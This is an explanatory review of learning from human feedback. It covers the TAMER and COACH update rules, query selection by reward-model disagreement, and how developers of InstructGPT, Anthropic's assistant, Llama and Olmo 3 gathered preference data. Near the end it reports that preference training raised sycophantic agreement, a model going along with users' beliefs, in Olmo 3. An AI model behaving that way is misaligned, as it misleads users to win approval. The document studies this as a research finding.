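A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from now on. Both totals give less weight to later rewards. The advantage is positive when an action is better than the agent's usual behaviour. As a good action becomes the agent's usual behaviour, its advantage falls to zero.

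The dog experiment doesn't match this formula exactly. When the dog repeats its usual route, the advantage is zero, yet participants gave that step −18.3. This may be harmless, because the method MacGlashan and colleagues built on the formula still works when a trainer is uniformly too harsh or too generous in a given state.

That method is COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a second model that estimates whether each step went better or worse than expected. The critic's output is an estimate of the advantage. COACH uses the trainer's signal f in its place, so it needs no critic and no model of the trainer. Write θ for the policy's parameters, π(s, a) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and α for the size of each adjustment. The basic update is

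change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes the action more probable. Praise moves them in that direction, punishment moves them in the opposite direction, and silence leaves them unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the agent taking some actions, and so receiving feedback on them, more often than others. If the average signal for each action equals Q(s, a) minus any amount that is the same for all actions in that state, these updates lead to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

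A trainer may also want to reward a whole sequence of actions. COACH therefore keeps an eligibility trace e, a running total of recent gradients in which older ones fade. With λ between 0 and 1, each step performs

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), then θ ← θ + α × f × e

MacGlashan and colleagues trained a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, they applied each feedback signal to actions from six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds. Actions before that also received credit, multiplied by λ for each step further back. For ordinary signals λ was 0.95, so an action one second further back counted for about 21% as much. For a special +4 reward λ was 0.9999, and the same action counted for 99.7% as much. The trainer could therefore reward either the most recent actions or a long manoeuvre.

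### Praise that fades

An earlier version of the paper by MacGlashan and colleagues uses three actions to show how one action's advantage can change sign. The same argument works for the dog's three routes with invented values of 0 for the route through the green squares, 6 for the long way round and 10 for the short way round. The trainer's signal is the value of the route taken minus the value of the dog's usual route.

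| The dog's usual route | Signal for crossing the green squares | Signal for the long way | Signal for the short way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the green squares (0) | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| The long way (6) | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| The short way (10) | −10 | −4 | 0 |

The dog earns +10 for taking the short route when it is badly behaved and nothing once taking that route is a habit, although the route and the trainer's wishes stay the same.

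Now suppose a program treats each signal as a measurement of a fixed reward. While the dog is still crossing the green squares, it tries each of the other routes, and the program records 6 for the long way and 10 for the short way. The dog starts taking the short way. As its usual performance rises to 6 and then to 8, the trainer's praise falls to +4 and then +2. If the program moves its estimate halfway towards each new signal, the estimate for the short way drops from 10 to 7 and then to 4.5. This is below the 6 recorded for the long way, so the dog switches to the worse route, even though every signal for the better one was praise. The trainer can correct this by scolding the dog, but has to teach it the short way again.

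With COACH, the +4 and the +2 both make the short way more probable, the second by less, and a later zero changes nothing.

The mistake is to compare numbers with different baselines. The 6 meant "six better than crossing the green squares", while the 2 meant "two better than a dog that is already good". Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, point out that taking the highest-rated action would still be right if TAMER's model could keep up with the changing signal. The problem arises when some of the model's estimates are out of date.

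MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real robot that was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. Using TAMER, they taught it the first rule with many rapid rewards and then taught it the second. When they showed the robot both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once, and it drove forward. The single reward was less than the model had predicted, so it pulled the estimate for staying below the estimate for moving.

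One of the researchers used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined earlier lessons. The researcher deliberately gave the kind of feedback that COACH expects, so the result is weak evidence of how an ordinary user would fare.

When the simulated trainer's signals in a grid task equalled the exact advantage, COACH did best and 29% of TAMER runs never improved. When the trainer instead judged each action by a fixed standard, both methods did well and TAMER was slightly better. The 29% figure is weak evidence against the original TAMER, because the update rule printed for this test adds part of each signal to the estimate, whereas Knox and Stone's rule moves the estimate towards the signal.

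Shah and colleagues show that COACH does not account for how much the trainer prefers early rewards to late ones, so it can converge to the wrong policy when the feedback is a plain reward for each step. They propose a corrected version and prove that it converges for three kinds of feedback if the trainer is consistent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to learning from raw pixels in Minecraft.

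### Neither method chooses a question

TAMER takes the action with the highest predicted approval, and COACH samples an action from its current policy. Neither computes which question to ask, or estimates its uncertainty or how much it would learn from the trainer's reaction. A TAMER agent that already predicts the trainer's approval with high confidence will keep repeating the same action, even though that action would score near zero on information gain.

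With TAMER and COACH, the agent's own behaviour determines what the trainer sees. In that respect, they most resemble on-policy sampling in language-model training, rather than query by committee or information gain. The advantage of feedback on current behaviour is that people comment on mistakes the agent is making now, in situations it actually reaches, and no calculation is needed to find them.

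The trainer chooses which behaviour to give feedback on. Warnell and colleagues' trainers gave about one signal for every 25 time steps. A trainer can ignore what the agent already does well and react to what needs work, but a rater who receives a preference query can only judge what somebody else has chosen to show.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

The TAMER and COACH papers deal with games and robots, so any lesson for language models is an inference from how the methods work.

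The resemblance is closest when both responses come from the current model. The second response is then a sample of the model's usual behaviour, and the rater's choice indicates whether the first is better than usual. The same response therefore wins less often as the model improves, just as the trainer praises the same action less as the agent improves. Suppose a response has a true score of 5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it has an 88% chance of beating an early model's typical response, which scores 3, and a 50% chance of beating a later model's typical response, which scores 5.

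But the record of a comparison includes the opponent. A response that scores 5 wins 88% of the time against responses that score 3 and 50% of the time against responses that score 5. Both results imply the same score, so a reward model can combine old and new labels without treating them as contradictory. A stored "+6" doesn't include the baseline it was judged against. Old comparisons keep their meaning, although distributional shift can still make them less useful.

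The raters also differ from the dog's trainers, who had watched it for two rounds and whose standards depended on what they had seen. Developers usually divide comparisons among many raters, who see isolated pairs and may not know whether the model has improved since last month. These raters can't deliberately reduce their praise as the model improves, or reward a half-learned skill. They have to use the other response in the pair as a baseline, whereas a COACH trainer can remember the agent's earlier behaviour.

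A language model's response is also much longer than the behaviour that TAMER's trainers judged. Knox and Stone could treat a signal as a direct label because it referred to an action or two within the last second. A language model picks its response word by word, but the rater gives one verdict on the whole text. That verdict doesn't show which sentence made the response lose the comparison, so training has to solve the problem of assigning credit, which TAMER had left to an attentive trainer.

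Finally, COACH learns only while somebody is giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues thought this would take far too much human time for agents that need thousands of hours of practice. Their reward model could keep scoring the agent when no one was watching. For their Atari agents, they passed its scores to an algorithm called advantage actor-critic, which calculates how much better each action was than the agent's usual behaviour. Because the algorithm calculated this advantage, which a COACH trainer has to estimate by eye, their raters could judge clips without knowing anything about the agent's history.

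## Did selecting queries by disagreement beat random choice in neural networks?

People training TAMER and COACH agents saw whatever the agent happened to do. The 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues chose which parts of the agent's behaviour to show people. It was an early test of selection by disagreement in deep neural networks, whose rewards can't be written as a weighted sum of a few features. The gain over random choice was uneven, and five years later the same idea brought no measurable gain on a language model.

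### Clips chosen by three reward models

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the labels collected so far. To choose queries, they drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and asked people to compare those with the highest variance across the models' predictions.

People answered 700 queries for each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. Most raters were contractors who had read a short description of the task, and they took three to five seconds per query. On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. Agents learned a good deal in most of them and matched ordinary reinforcement learning in some, but in Qbert the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that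 game are confusing.

None of this shows how much the selection rule contributed, so Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, repeating the experiments with one part of the method removed. A program labeled the comparisons, always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. They averaged results over five runs for each robot task and three for each game.

One ablation kept the three reward models but picked the pairs at random. The clips still came from the agent as it trained, so the comparison isolates the selection rule. Christiano and colleagues concluded that choosing by variance made performance worse in some tasks, and they called the variance "a crude approximation". They published the results as learning curves, without a table of scores. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, summarised the results as showing that active selection improved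 performance in around three-quarters of the tasks. This is only moderate evidence for active selection, because there were few runs per task and the simulated rater never made a mistake.

Another ablation gathered all the queries at the start of training, and it did badly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The cause was distributional shift, as the reward model had learned from clips of the agent's early play and captured only part of what makes play good.

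The full system avoided this by asking questions throughout training. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed the behaviour of an untrained agent, and the system requested the rest at a gradually falling rate. For Atari, the reward models learned only from the latest 3,000 labels, so that judgements of recent behaviour had enough weight. Keeping the queries up to date with the agent clearly mattered, but the benefit of choosing among them depended on the task.

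Christiano and colleagues also had little financial reason to refine the selection rule. Training an Atari agent took about a day on a machine rented for $700 a month, so the compute cost about $25. Collecting 5,000 labels took about five hours, which cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were so close, they argued that reducing the number of labels further already brought diminishing returns. They wrote that a system should ideally choose queries by their expected value of information, but left that to future work.

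### Later tests on simulated robots

Robot manipulation needed many more labels. PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) has the robot explore without any reward before the first query, so that early clips show varied behaviour. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE rescores the robot's stored experience so that the robot can learn from old attempts again. It uses an ensemble of reward models to pick informative comparisons. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reports that PEBBLE still needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer.

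Asking people that many questions about a drawer would be impractical, so researchers mostly used simulated raters. B-Pref, a benchmark that Lee, Smith and colleagues published in the same year, provides scripted raters, including some that make mistakes.

Hejna and Sadigh reduced the number of labels by first training a reward model on comparisons from ten other tasks, then adapting it to each new task. This generally matched PEBBLE's results with a twentieth of the new labels. Their method still chose queries by disagreement, which improved performance in some tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference in others. Training on related tasks first evidently saved far more labels than the selection rule did, although it required comparisons for those tasks too. In these experiments, people didn't have to label those comparisons because a program generated them from known rewards.

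*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small effect. Its method trains agents for several teachers with different preferences. In one experiment, a simulated running robot had one teacher who preferred speed and another who preferred to save energy. The method normally picks pairs of clips at random from the robot's early exploration. The researchers compared this with a rule that drew ten times as many candidates and chose the pairs with the highest entropy, a measure of the reward model's uncertainty. The entropy rule did consistently but only slightly better over five runs. The test was fairly favourable to this rule because entropy can't separate noise from a lack of data, which matters little when scripted teachers answer consistently.

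The length of the clips made a bigger difference. With 300 queries per teacher, single-step clips led to faster learning at first, but 50-step clips produced better results in the end. Adikari and colleagues concluded that the amount of behaviour in each query matters more than which clips the teacher sees. But they held the number of queries fixed, and longer clips take a person longer to watch. Christiano and colleagues had found in 2017 that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the team chose the shortest length at which judging time became roughly proportional to clip length.

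### The same formula with different uncertainty estimates

The strongest support for selecting queries by disagreement comes from *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), which tested active selection without on-policy sampling. It selected pairs of clips from recordings of past behaviour and trained both the reward model and the policy on those recordings alone.

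On many standard datasets, an agent trained with every reward set to zero did about as well as one trained with the true rewards, because it imitated competent behaviour in the recordings. A better reward model could hardly improve the agent's performance on those datasets, so Shin and colleagues concentrated on five where the reward made a substantial difference.

They estimated uncertainty with either an ensemble of seven reward models that started from different random values, or dropout, which runs a single model many times with random parts switched off. With each method, they selected queries either by disagreement, measured by counting each prediction as a vote, or by information gain. In the table, 100 is the score of a policy trained on the true reward and 0 is that of a random policy. The labels are simulated, and each figure is an average of three runs.

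| Dataset | Random queries | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small maze** | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| **Medium maze** | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| **Running robot** | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| **Merging traffic** | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| **Kitchen robot** | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

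Choosing queries by ensemble disagreement beat choosing them at random on four of the five datasets. When the uncertainty estimates came from dropout instead, disagreement did worse than random choice on four of the five, and information gain did worse on all five. A selection formula can therefore do worse than random choice when its uncertainty estimates are poor.

The ranking also depended on how the policy learned from the finished reward model. When Shin and colleagues trained the policy with another standard algorithm, random queries beat ensemble disagreement in both mazes, by 87.0 to 54.8 in the small one and 41.1 to 33.1 in the medium one.

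Selecting queries by disagreement made the reward models more accurate. In the traffic task, after ten rounds of queries, the reward model trained on pairs chosen this way predicted 88% of held-out comparisons correctly, compared with 84% for the one trained on random pairs. Yet the more accurate model produced the worse policy, which scored 89.0 against 110.1. With three runs, part of that gap may be luck. But in the medium maze, selecting by dropout disagreement also gave higher accuracy than random queries and a much worse policy. These results fit the value-of-information calculation, which implies that knowing more about a rater's preferences need not lead to better decisions.

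For the running robot, selecting by disagreement helped most when the reward models had first been trained on 50 random comparisons, and less when they had started with 25 or 100. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 labels are too few for the ensemble to estimate its uncertainty, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without further selection. If so, a developer cannot easily tell in advance when the method will work best.

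### What changed when people answered

Shin and colleagues then recruited six people to teach an agent where to go in the medium maze. They couldn't retrain an ensemble quickly enough to choose each query while a participant waited, so each person answered 100 random queries. Each selection method later picked 15 of those answers to learn from.

On the maze's original scale, random selection averaged 119.75 across the six people and ensemble disagreement averaged 117.25, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Random selection was ahead for four of the six. When the researchers pooled all 600 answers and again picked 15, random selection scored 122.5 and disagreement 122.6. Shin and colleagues attribute disagreement's lost advantage to the small supply of questions, because selection helps more when there are more candidates. That is plausible, but six people and differences of two or three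 points are too little evidence to settle it. The study shows that a clear lead in simulation can disappear when people answer the questions.

Hejna and Sadigh found another reason for this. When they moved from scripted teachers to people, the clips with the most disagreement often looked identical. Nobody could tell which of two movements was better when they differed only slightly in the robot's joint positions. The researchers let people skip difficult queries and increased the share of random ones.

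In principle, the variance formula should give such pairs a score near zero. They probably score higher because the models receive exact joint positions, which a person watching a video can't see. One model may strongly prefer the first clip and another the second, even though a rater would find the clips equally good. A human answer would do little to resolve this disagreement. Information gain has the same weakness, because it uses the reward models' own predictions to estimate how hard a question is for the rater.

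### A test on a language reward model

Developers have more reason to save labels in language tasks than in Atari games. Gleave and Irving assume that a person needs five minutes to compare two summaries. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would take one full-time worker more than four years. They knew of no earlier work that had fine-tuned a language model while actively selecting data for human feedback.

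Gleave and Irving used a dataset that Stiennon and colleagues had published in 2020, in which people compared automatically generated summaries of Reddit posts. They hid the labels of its 92,858 training comparisons and let each method reveal 4,096 of them. At every step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random, chose one, and trained the reward model, which had 417 million parameters, on its label. They compared random choice with uncertainty sampling, with the variance rule that Christiano and colleagues had used, and with Thompson sampling, which picks one ensemble member at random and chooses the comparison for which that member predicts the highest reward.

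The researchers ran each rule five times from different random starting points and measured how often the reward model's choices matched those of human raters on comparisons it had not been trained on. None of the three active rules produced significantly more accurate reward models than random choice did. The same was true after 1,024 labels, and when they tested the models on summaries of news articles instead of Reddit posts.

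Gleave and Irving attribute the failure of uncertainty sampling to noise in the human answers, which varies greatly from one pair of summaries to another. The variance rule also failed, though it should avoid that problem. The ensemble's uncertainty estimates may have been poor, the formula may have used good estimates badly, or the comparisons may all have been about equally informative.

Real labels don't show the true probability of each answer, so to check the estimates, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. They then drew artificial labels from those predictions, trained ensembles on part of the data, and measured how far each ensemble's predictions were from the first model's. If the estimates were good, an ensemble's members would disagree most on the comparisons where the ensemble was most wrong.

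The correlation between disagreement and error was weak. It was 0.25 with three ensemble members, the number Christiano and colleagues had used, and only 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving calculated that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The predicted probabilities were well calibrated, so when the model gave an answer a 70% chance, raters chose that answer about 70% of the time. The ensemble still could not reliably identify the comparisons where it had more to learn.

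Poor estimates may not fully explain this result. Under standard statistical assumptions, a correlation of 0.36 would still put the most disputed of 16 comparisons about two-thirds of the way up a ranking by error, while a random one would be halfway up on average. Selecting by disagreement should therefore have helped a little. But the experiment could hardly have detected a small gain, because even with the full training set this model agreed with raters only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result is stronger evidence against a large saving in this setting than against a small one.

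### Ensemble members that resemble each other

Gleave and Irving suspect that the estimates were poor because every member of the ensemble started as a copy of the same pretrained language model. They gave each copy a new, randomly initialised final layer and a different random half of the labels, then fine-tuned the whole network. The other layers were identical at the start, and fine-tuning on a few thousand labels probably changed them little.

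Suppose that raters would choose summary A only 20% of the time, but something in the pretrained model biases its fine-tuned copies toward A. Four copies might predict probabilities of 0.68, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72 that raters choose A. All four are badly wrong, but the variance of their predictions is only 0.0002, compared with 0.16 for the pair that divided the committee in the earlier example. The variance rule would therefore skip this comparison, even though raters' answers to it could correct all four models.

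The robot studies had less of this problem. Christiano and colleagues used small networks without a shared pretrained model, and Shin and colleagues found that different random starting values were enough to make their reward models diverse. With language models, learning from a few thousand labels is possible only because the reward models start from a shared pretrained model. Gleave and Irving therefore expect that staying close to the pretrained model reduces the number of labels needed but makes it harder to choose the best comparisons to label.

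Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because they never built an ensemble from separately pretrained models. They propose doing so, perhaps with several smaller models in place of one large one. They also suggest using a hypermodel, a network that generates another network's parameters from a random input. It could replace thousands of ensemble members, which would need far too much memory.

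Gleave and Irving also warn that their experiment may understate the benefit of active selection, because it drew every candidate from a fixed pool of comparisons already chosen for raters. A method that could create new pairs of summaries might have found more informative ones. Wilson and colleagues' control experiments support this point, since active selection saved the most labels when random pairs were often nearly indistinguishable. Summarisation is also a narrow task, in which random choice may be unusually hard to beat. In 2026, Asghari and colleagues avoided both limits by using new responses to a wider range of prompts.

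## How do developers of large models collect preferences?

In 2022, the year Gleave and Irving published their test, OpenAI and Anthropic described how they had collected comparisons from people. Meta did the same for Llama 2 in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024. The companies differed in who wrote the prompts, how many responses a rater saw and how often a new model replaced the old one. None of the accounts describes a formula for estimating which pair would be most informative to label. In 2025, the developers of Olmo 3 built their preference data without hiring anyone to compare responses.

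### InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on a web page called the Playground. OpenAI removed near-duplicates and took at most 200 prompts from any one user. Labellers wrote the prompts for the first InstructGPT models because customers had rarely given instructions to the original GPT-3.

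OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses settles 36 pairs, but the 36 answers depend on one another. There are 362,880 ways to rank nine responses, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 separate comparisons could carry. Because of this redundancy, when OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning the particular examples instead of a general pattern. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step solved the problem. The training set had 33,000 prompts, which would give between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many responses the contractors ranked.

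Most of the responses came from models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on example answers, and some came from models it had already trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI noted that developers can keep repeating the cycle, collecting new comparisons of the current best model's responses each time.

Anthropic had its raters hold conversations with the model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a crowdworker wrote a message on any topic, chose between two responses and continued the conversation from the chosen one, so each choice affected the next prompt. The two responses could come from the same model or from different ones. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons.

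Anthropic collected the data in three parts. For the harmlessness comparisons, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

| Part | Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base** | A starting model that behaved much like a language model prompted with examples of good dialogue | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| **Rejection sampling** | The same starting model, with a reward model picking the best of several responses, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
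| **Online** | A succession of models trained by RLHF, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

The online phase made Anthropic's procedure an early example of regularly refreshed collection, but it contributed only about 14% of the comparisons. During this phase, Anthropic often had several RLHF models answering at once, which let the researchers measure progress between versions. They thought it might also make the data more varied.

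Anthropic refreshed the data partly because the reward model predicted people's choices less accurately when both responses had high scores. It suggested three causes: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two good responses tend to have similar scores. New labels can make up for the shortage of examples, but they can't help the model choose between two equally good responses.

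### More near-ties as Llama 2 improved

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356. Annotators wrote a prompt and then compared responses from two variants of the model. The variants ran at different temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses words. Meta asked about pairs instead of longer rankings so that the same amount of work would cover a wider range of prompts. To limit distributional shift, it collected comparisons of the latest models' responses before each new round of tuning.

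Annotators also recorded how much better their chosen response was. As the model improved, the share of comparisons marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, and the share marked "significantly better" fell. According to Meta, this is because two responses from a good model are often equally good.

These near-ties were much harder to predict. On Meta's own test data, the helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when one response was significantly better, 67.5% when it was better, 60.9% when it was slightly better and 54.7% when the difference was negligible. People also agreed with one another less often on similar responses, so at least part of the drop came from noise in the annotators' choices.

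Random pairing becomes less efficient as the model improves. An early model often produces one good response and one bad one by chance, but a later model may produce two good ones that differ only in style. An acquisition function could in principle help most at this stage, if it could distinguish a true tie from a difference that the reward model cannot yet detect.

Meta used simpler remedies. It made the two responses less alike by using different model variants and temperatures, and it had annotators start with fairly simple prompts before moving on to harder ones. In Meta's tests, models' responses to prompts from later batches received lower reward scores, which suggests that the prompts did become harder. Near-ties still became more common despite these measures.

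Meta also changed the reward model's training penalty. With d for the score gap in favour of the preferred response and σ for the logistic function, Llama 2 used

penalty = −log σ(d − m)

with a margin m that was larger when the annotator had a stronger preference. In one version, m was 1 for "significantly better" and 0 for the weakest rating. A gap of 1 would then give a penalty of 0.69 for a strong preference instead of the usual 0.31, so the reward model would keep widening the gap. Average accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 63.0%, and Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3.

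### Llama 3's text and image models

For the text version of Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds of training and collected new comparisons in each. It deployed several models after every round and showed annotators responses from two of them. The models had different training data and different strengths, such as coding. Annotators wrote prompts over several turns of conversation, and Meta made the prompts more complex as the model improved, targeting areas where it was still weak. Annotators could edit the response they chose, so some prompts had three ranked responses (edited, chosen and rejected).

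Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons it had collected so far. For DPO, it used mainly the latest batches, because these better matched the model it was updating. For both, it kept only pairs in which the annotator had marked one response as "better" or "significantly better". Meta discarded the near-ties after paying people to judge them, so this filter did not reduce the number of labels collected. Meta published the share of comparisons in each subject area, including 82% for general English, but not the total number.

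For the image version, annotators rated pairs of responses on a seven-level scale. The responses came from a pool of the best recent models, which Meta updated every week. Meta also made pairs without human comparison by having a language model insert a subtle mistake, such as a different object or a wrong number, into a good answer about an image. The altered answer became the rejected response. Other rejected responses were answers discarded during rejection sampling, in which the model produces many answers and only the best are kept for training. For DPO, Meta dropped batches of human comparisons once the responses in them no longer resembled the current model's output.

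### Olmo 3's preference pairs

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 together with its training data, so outsiders can inspect the whole procedure. *Olmo 3* (2025) covers the Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models, which answer directly.

The Think models learned from pairs of responses to 200,000 prompts, built in the way Lambert describes. A large Qwen 3 model wrote every preferred response, a small one wrote every rejected response, and nobody compared the two. Geng and colleagues proposed this method, called delta learning, in 2025. It is based on the idea that the value of a pair depends mainly on the difference in quality between its two responses, and much less on how good either one is.

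The developers tested this on an early 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think. They either trained it to imitate the preferred responses or used DPO on the pairs. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters (preferred responses)** | 83.2 |
| **Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters (rejected responses)** | 35.1 |
| **Olmo 3 before this step** | 70.3 |
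| **Olmo 3 after imitating the preferred responses** | 64.5 |
| **Olmo 3 after DPO on the pairs** | 72.9 |

Imitating the preferred responses made the model worse on all ten benchmarks. The developers suspect that those responses were weaker than the examples the model had already learned from. The same responses became useful training data when the developers added bad responses for contrast. Most of the gain came in mathematics and coding, while the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

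This result doesn't contradict the theory of informative questions, because delta learning is meant to change the policy, not to find out what raters want. Any reasonable reward model can predict that the larger Qwen model usually wrote the better response, so information gain would score these pairs near zero, as it did the pair on which all four models predicted 0.95. But when DPO training starts, the policy and the starting model are identical, so every response to a prompt has the same score. DPO therefore predicts a 50% chance that the preferred response is better, however obvious the answer is, and every pair changes the policy at first.

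The Instruct models used about 260,000 prompts. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the pairs came from delta learning, 125,000 came from a GPT model acting as judge, and 10,000 covered conversations of several turns.

The method for making the judged pairs came from two earlier open models, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. Many different models answered each prompt, and an AI judge rated the answers. When the Olmo 3 developers switched to a better judge and newer response models, the results did not improve and sometimes got worse. They suspect the preferred and rejected responses were too similar because nearly all the new models were good. They then included responses from weaker models in every set and always used the worst response as the rejected one. They found these changes critical to the quality of the data.

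Llama 2's annotators had faced much the same problem, as two responses from good models were often close in quality. Meta dealt with this mainly by making the prompts harder, while the Olmo 3 developers made one of the responses worse.

Larger models usually write longer responses, and AI judges tend to prefer longer responses, so training on either kind of pair can make a model wordier than its developers intend. For the chat and multi-turn data, the Olmo 3 developers limited the difference in length between the two responses in a pair to 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

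Another side effect is sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with what the user believes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that its rate in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled after DPO and remained high after reinforcement learning. Training on the delta pairs alone raised the rate more than training on the judged pairs alone. A rule based on model size rewards whatever distinguishes the large model from the small one, including its flaws. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes a way to study such biases. It replaces the mixture of responses in a preference dataset for a small OLMo 2 model with responses from two models at a time, and varies the size and family of the two.

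### Rewards that need no comparison

After DPO, the Olmo 3 developers used reinforcement learning, with most rewards coming from programs that checked the responses. These programs compared answers to maths problems with the correct ones, ran tests on computer code, or checked whether responses obeyed instructions such as a required format. For general conversation, an AI judge gave each response a score between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer to compare it with. Programs could check responses to about 80% of the 104,869 prompts for the Think models and about 71% of the prompts for the Instruct models.

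Preference pairs still helped. On a subset of the benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter Think model averaged 71.9 when the developers applied reinforcement learning without DPO, and 74.1 when they applied DPO first. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Researchers have tried to extend this approach to tasks where no program can check the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write a list of weighted criteria based on a question and a reference answer. "Essential" criteria cover critical facts and safety, while "pitfall" criteria describe common mistakes.

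Fixed criteria can become outdated, just as a reward model trained on old responses can. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) therefore compares pairs of responses during reinforcement learning and turns the differences into new criteria, which can then be applied to many responses. This improved scores by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone. Both methods come from research papers, which don't show how widely companies use rubrics.

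Product users have also supplied prompts. Most of the InstructGPT prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and Olmo 3 used tens of thousands of prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots. The preferences came from contractors, AI judges or fixed rules rather than from these users.

Olmo 3 shows that developers can train a capable model without paying anyone for new comparisons. But human preferences may still be necessary, because its developers relied on Qwen and GPT models to write and judge responses, and the companies behind those models may have paid for many human labels. An open project can borrow other developers' models in this way, but the same approach may not work for a company trying to build the best model.

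### How much of the collection is on-policy?

Few documented procedures for collecting preferences for large models are on-policy in the strict sense, although developers and researchers often describe this collection as mostly on-policy. Several procedures fit only the looser use of the term that Lambert notes.

| Data | Source of the responses | Type of collection |
|---|---|---|
| **InstructGPT comparisons** | Mostly supervised models, some trained by reinforcement learning | Recent models |
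| **Anthropic, base and rejection-sampling data** | One starting model | On-policy for the first update at most |
| **Anthropic, online data** | A succession of RLHF models, often several at once | Recent models |
| **Llama 2 and Llama 3, new human comparisons** | Two variants of the latest models | Recent models |
| **Olmo 3, preference pairs** | Other developers' models | Fixed pool |
| **Olmo 3, reinforcement learning** | The model in training | Very nearly on-policy |

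It is more accurate to say that these companies collected human comparisons of responses from their own recent models, though this still leaves out some of the data they used. When Meta trained Llama 2's reward models, it also drew on public datasets containing about 1.5 million comparisons. More than a million of those came from Stack Exchange, where people had written the answers. Meta found no sign that the older data did harm.

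Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, which uses no human comparisons, comes closest to meeting the strict definition. It doesn't meet it exactly because, to avoid leaving processors idle, the system loads the updated model while responses are still in progress. A newer version of the model can therefore finish a long response that an older version began.

Compared with strict on-policy sampling, collecting responses from several recent models makes near-ties less likely and lets the developer use the same labels to measure which model is better. However, the responses match the policy less closely.

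### Selection without an uncertainty estimate

These developers used simple rules to choose comparisons, rather than choosing entirely at random. The rules don't require an estimate of what the reward model has yet to learn, and none of the developers describes an acquisition function.

Some selection rules apply to the prompt. Almost half of Anthropic's base comparisons came from workers trying to make the model behave badly, a practice called red-teaming, and Meta also had annotators write adversarial prompts for Llama 2. The worker looks for the model's weaknesses by hand, much as a COACH trainer decides which behaviour to react to. Red-teaming can distort the data. Because Anthropic's workers continued each conversation from the more harmful response, the later parts of the dataset showed conversations that were already going wrong. Anthropic believed this made it harder to train a model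 that was both helpful and harmless, and recommended that workers continue mainly from the better response.

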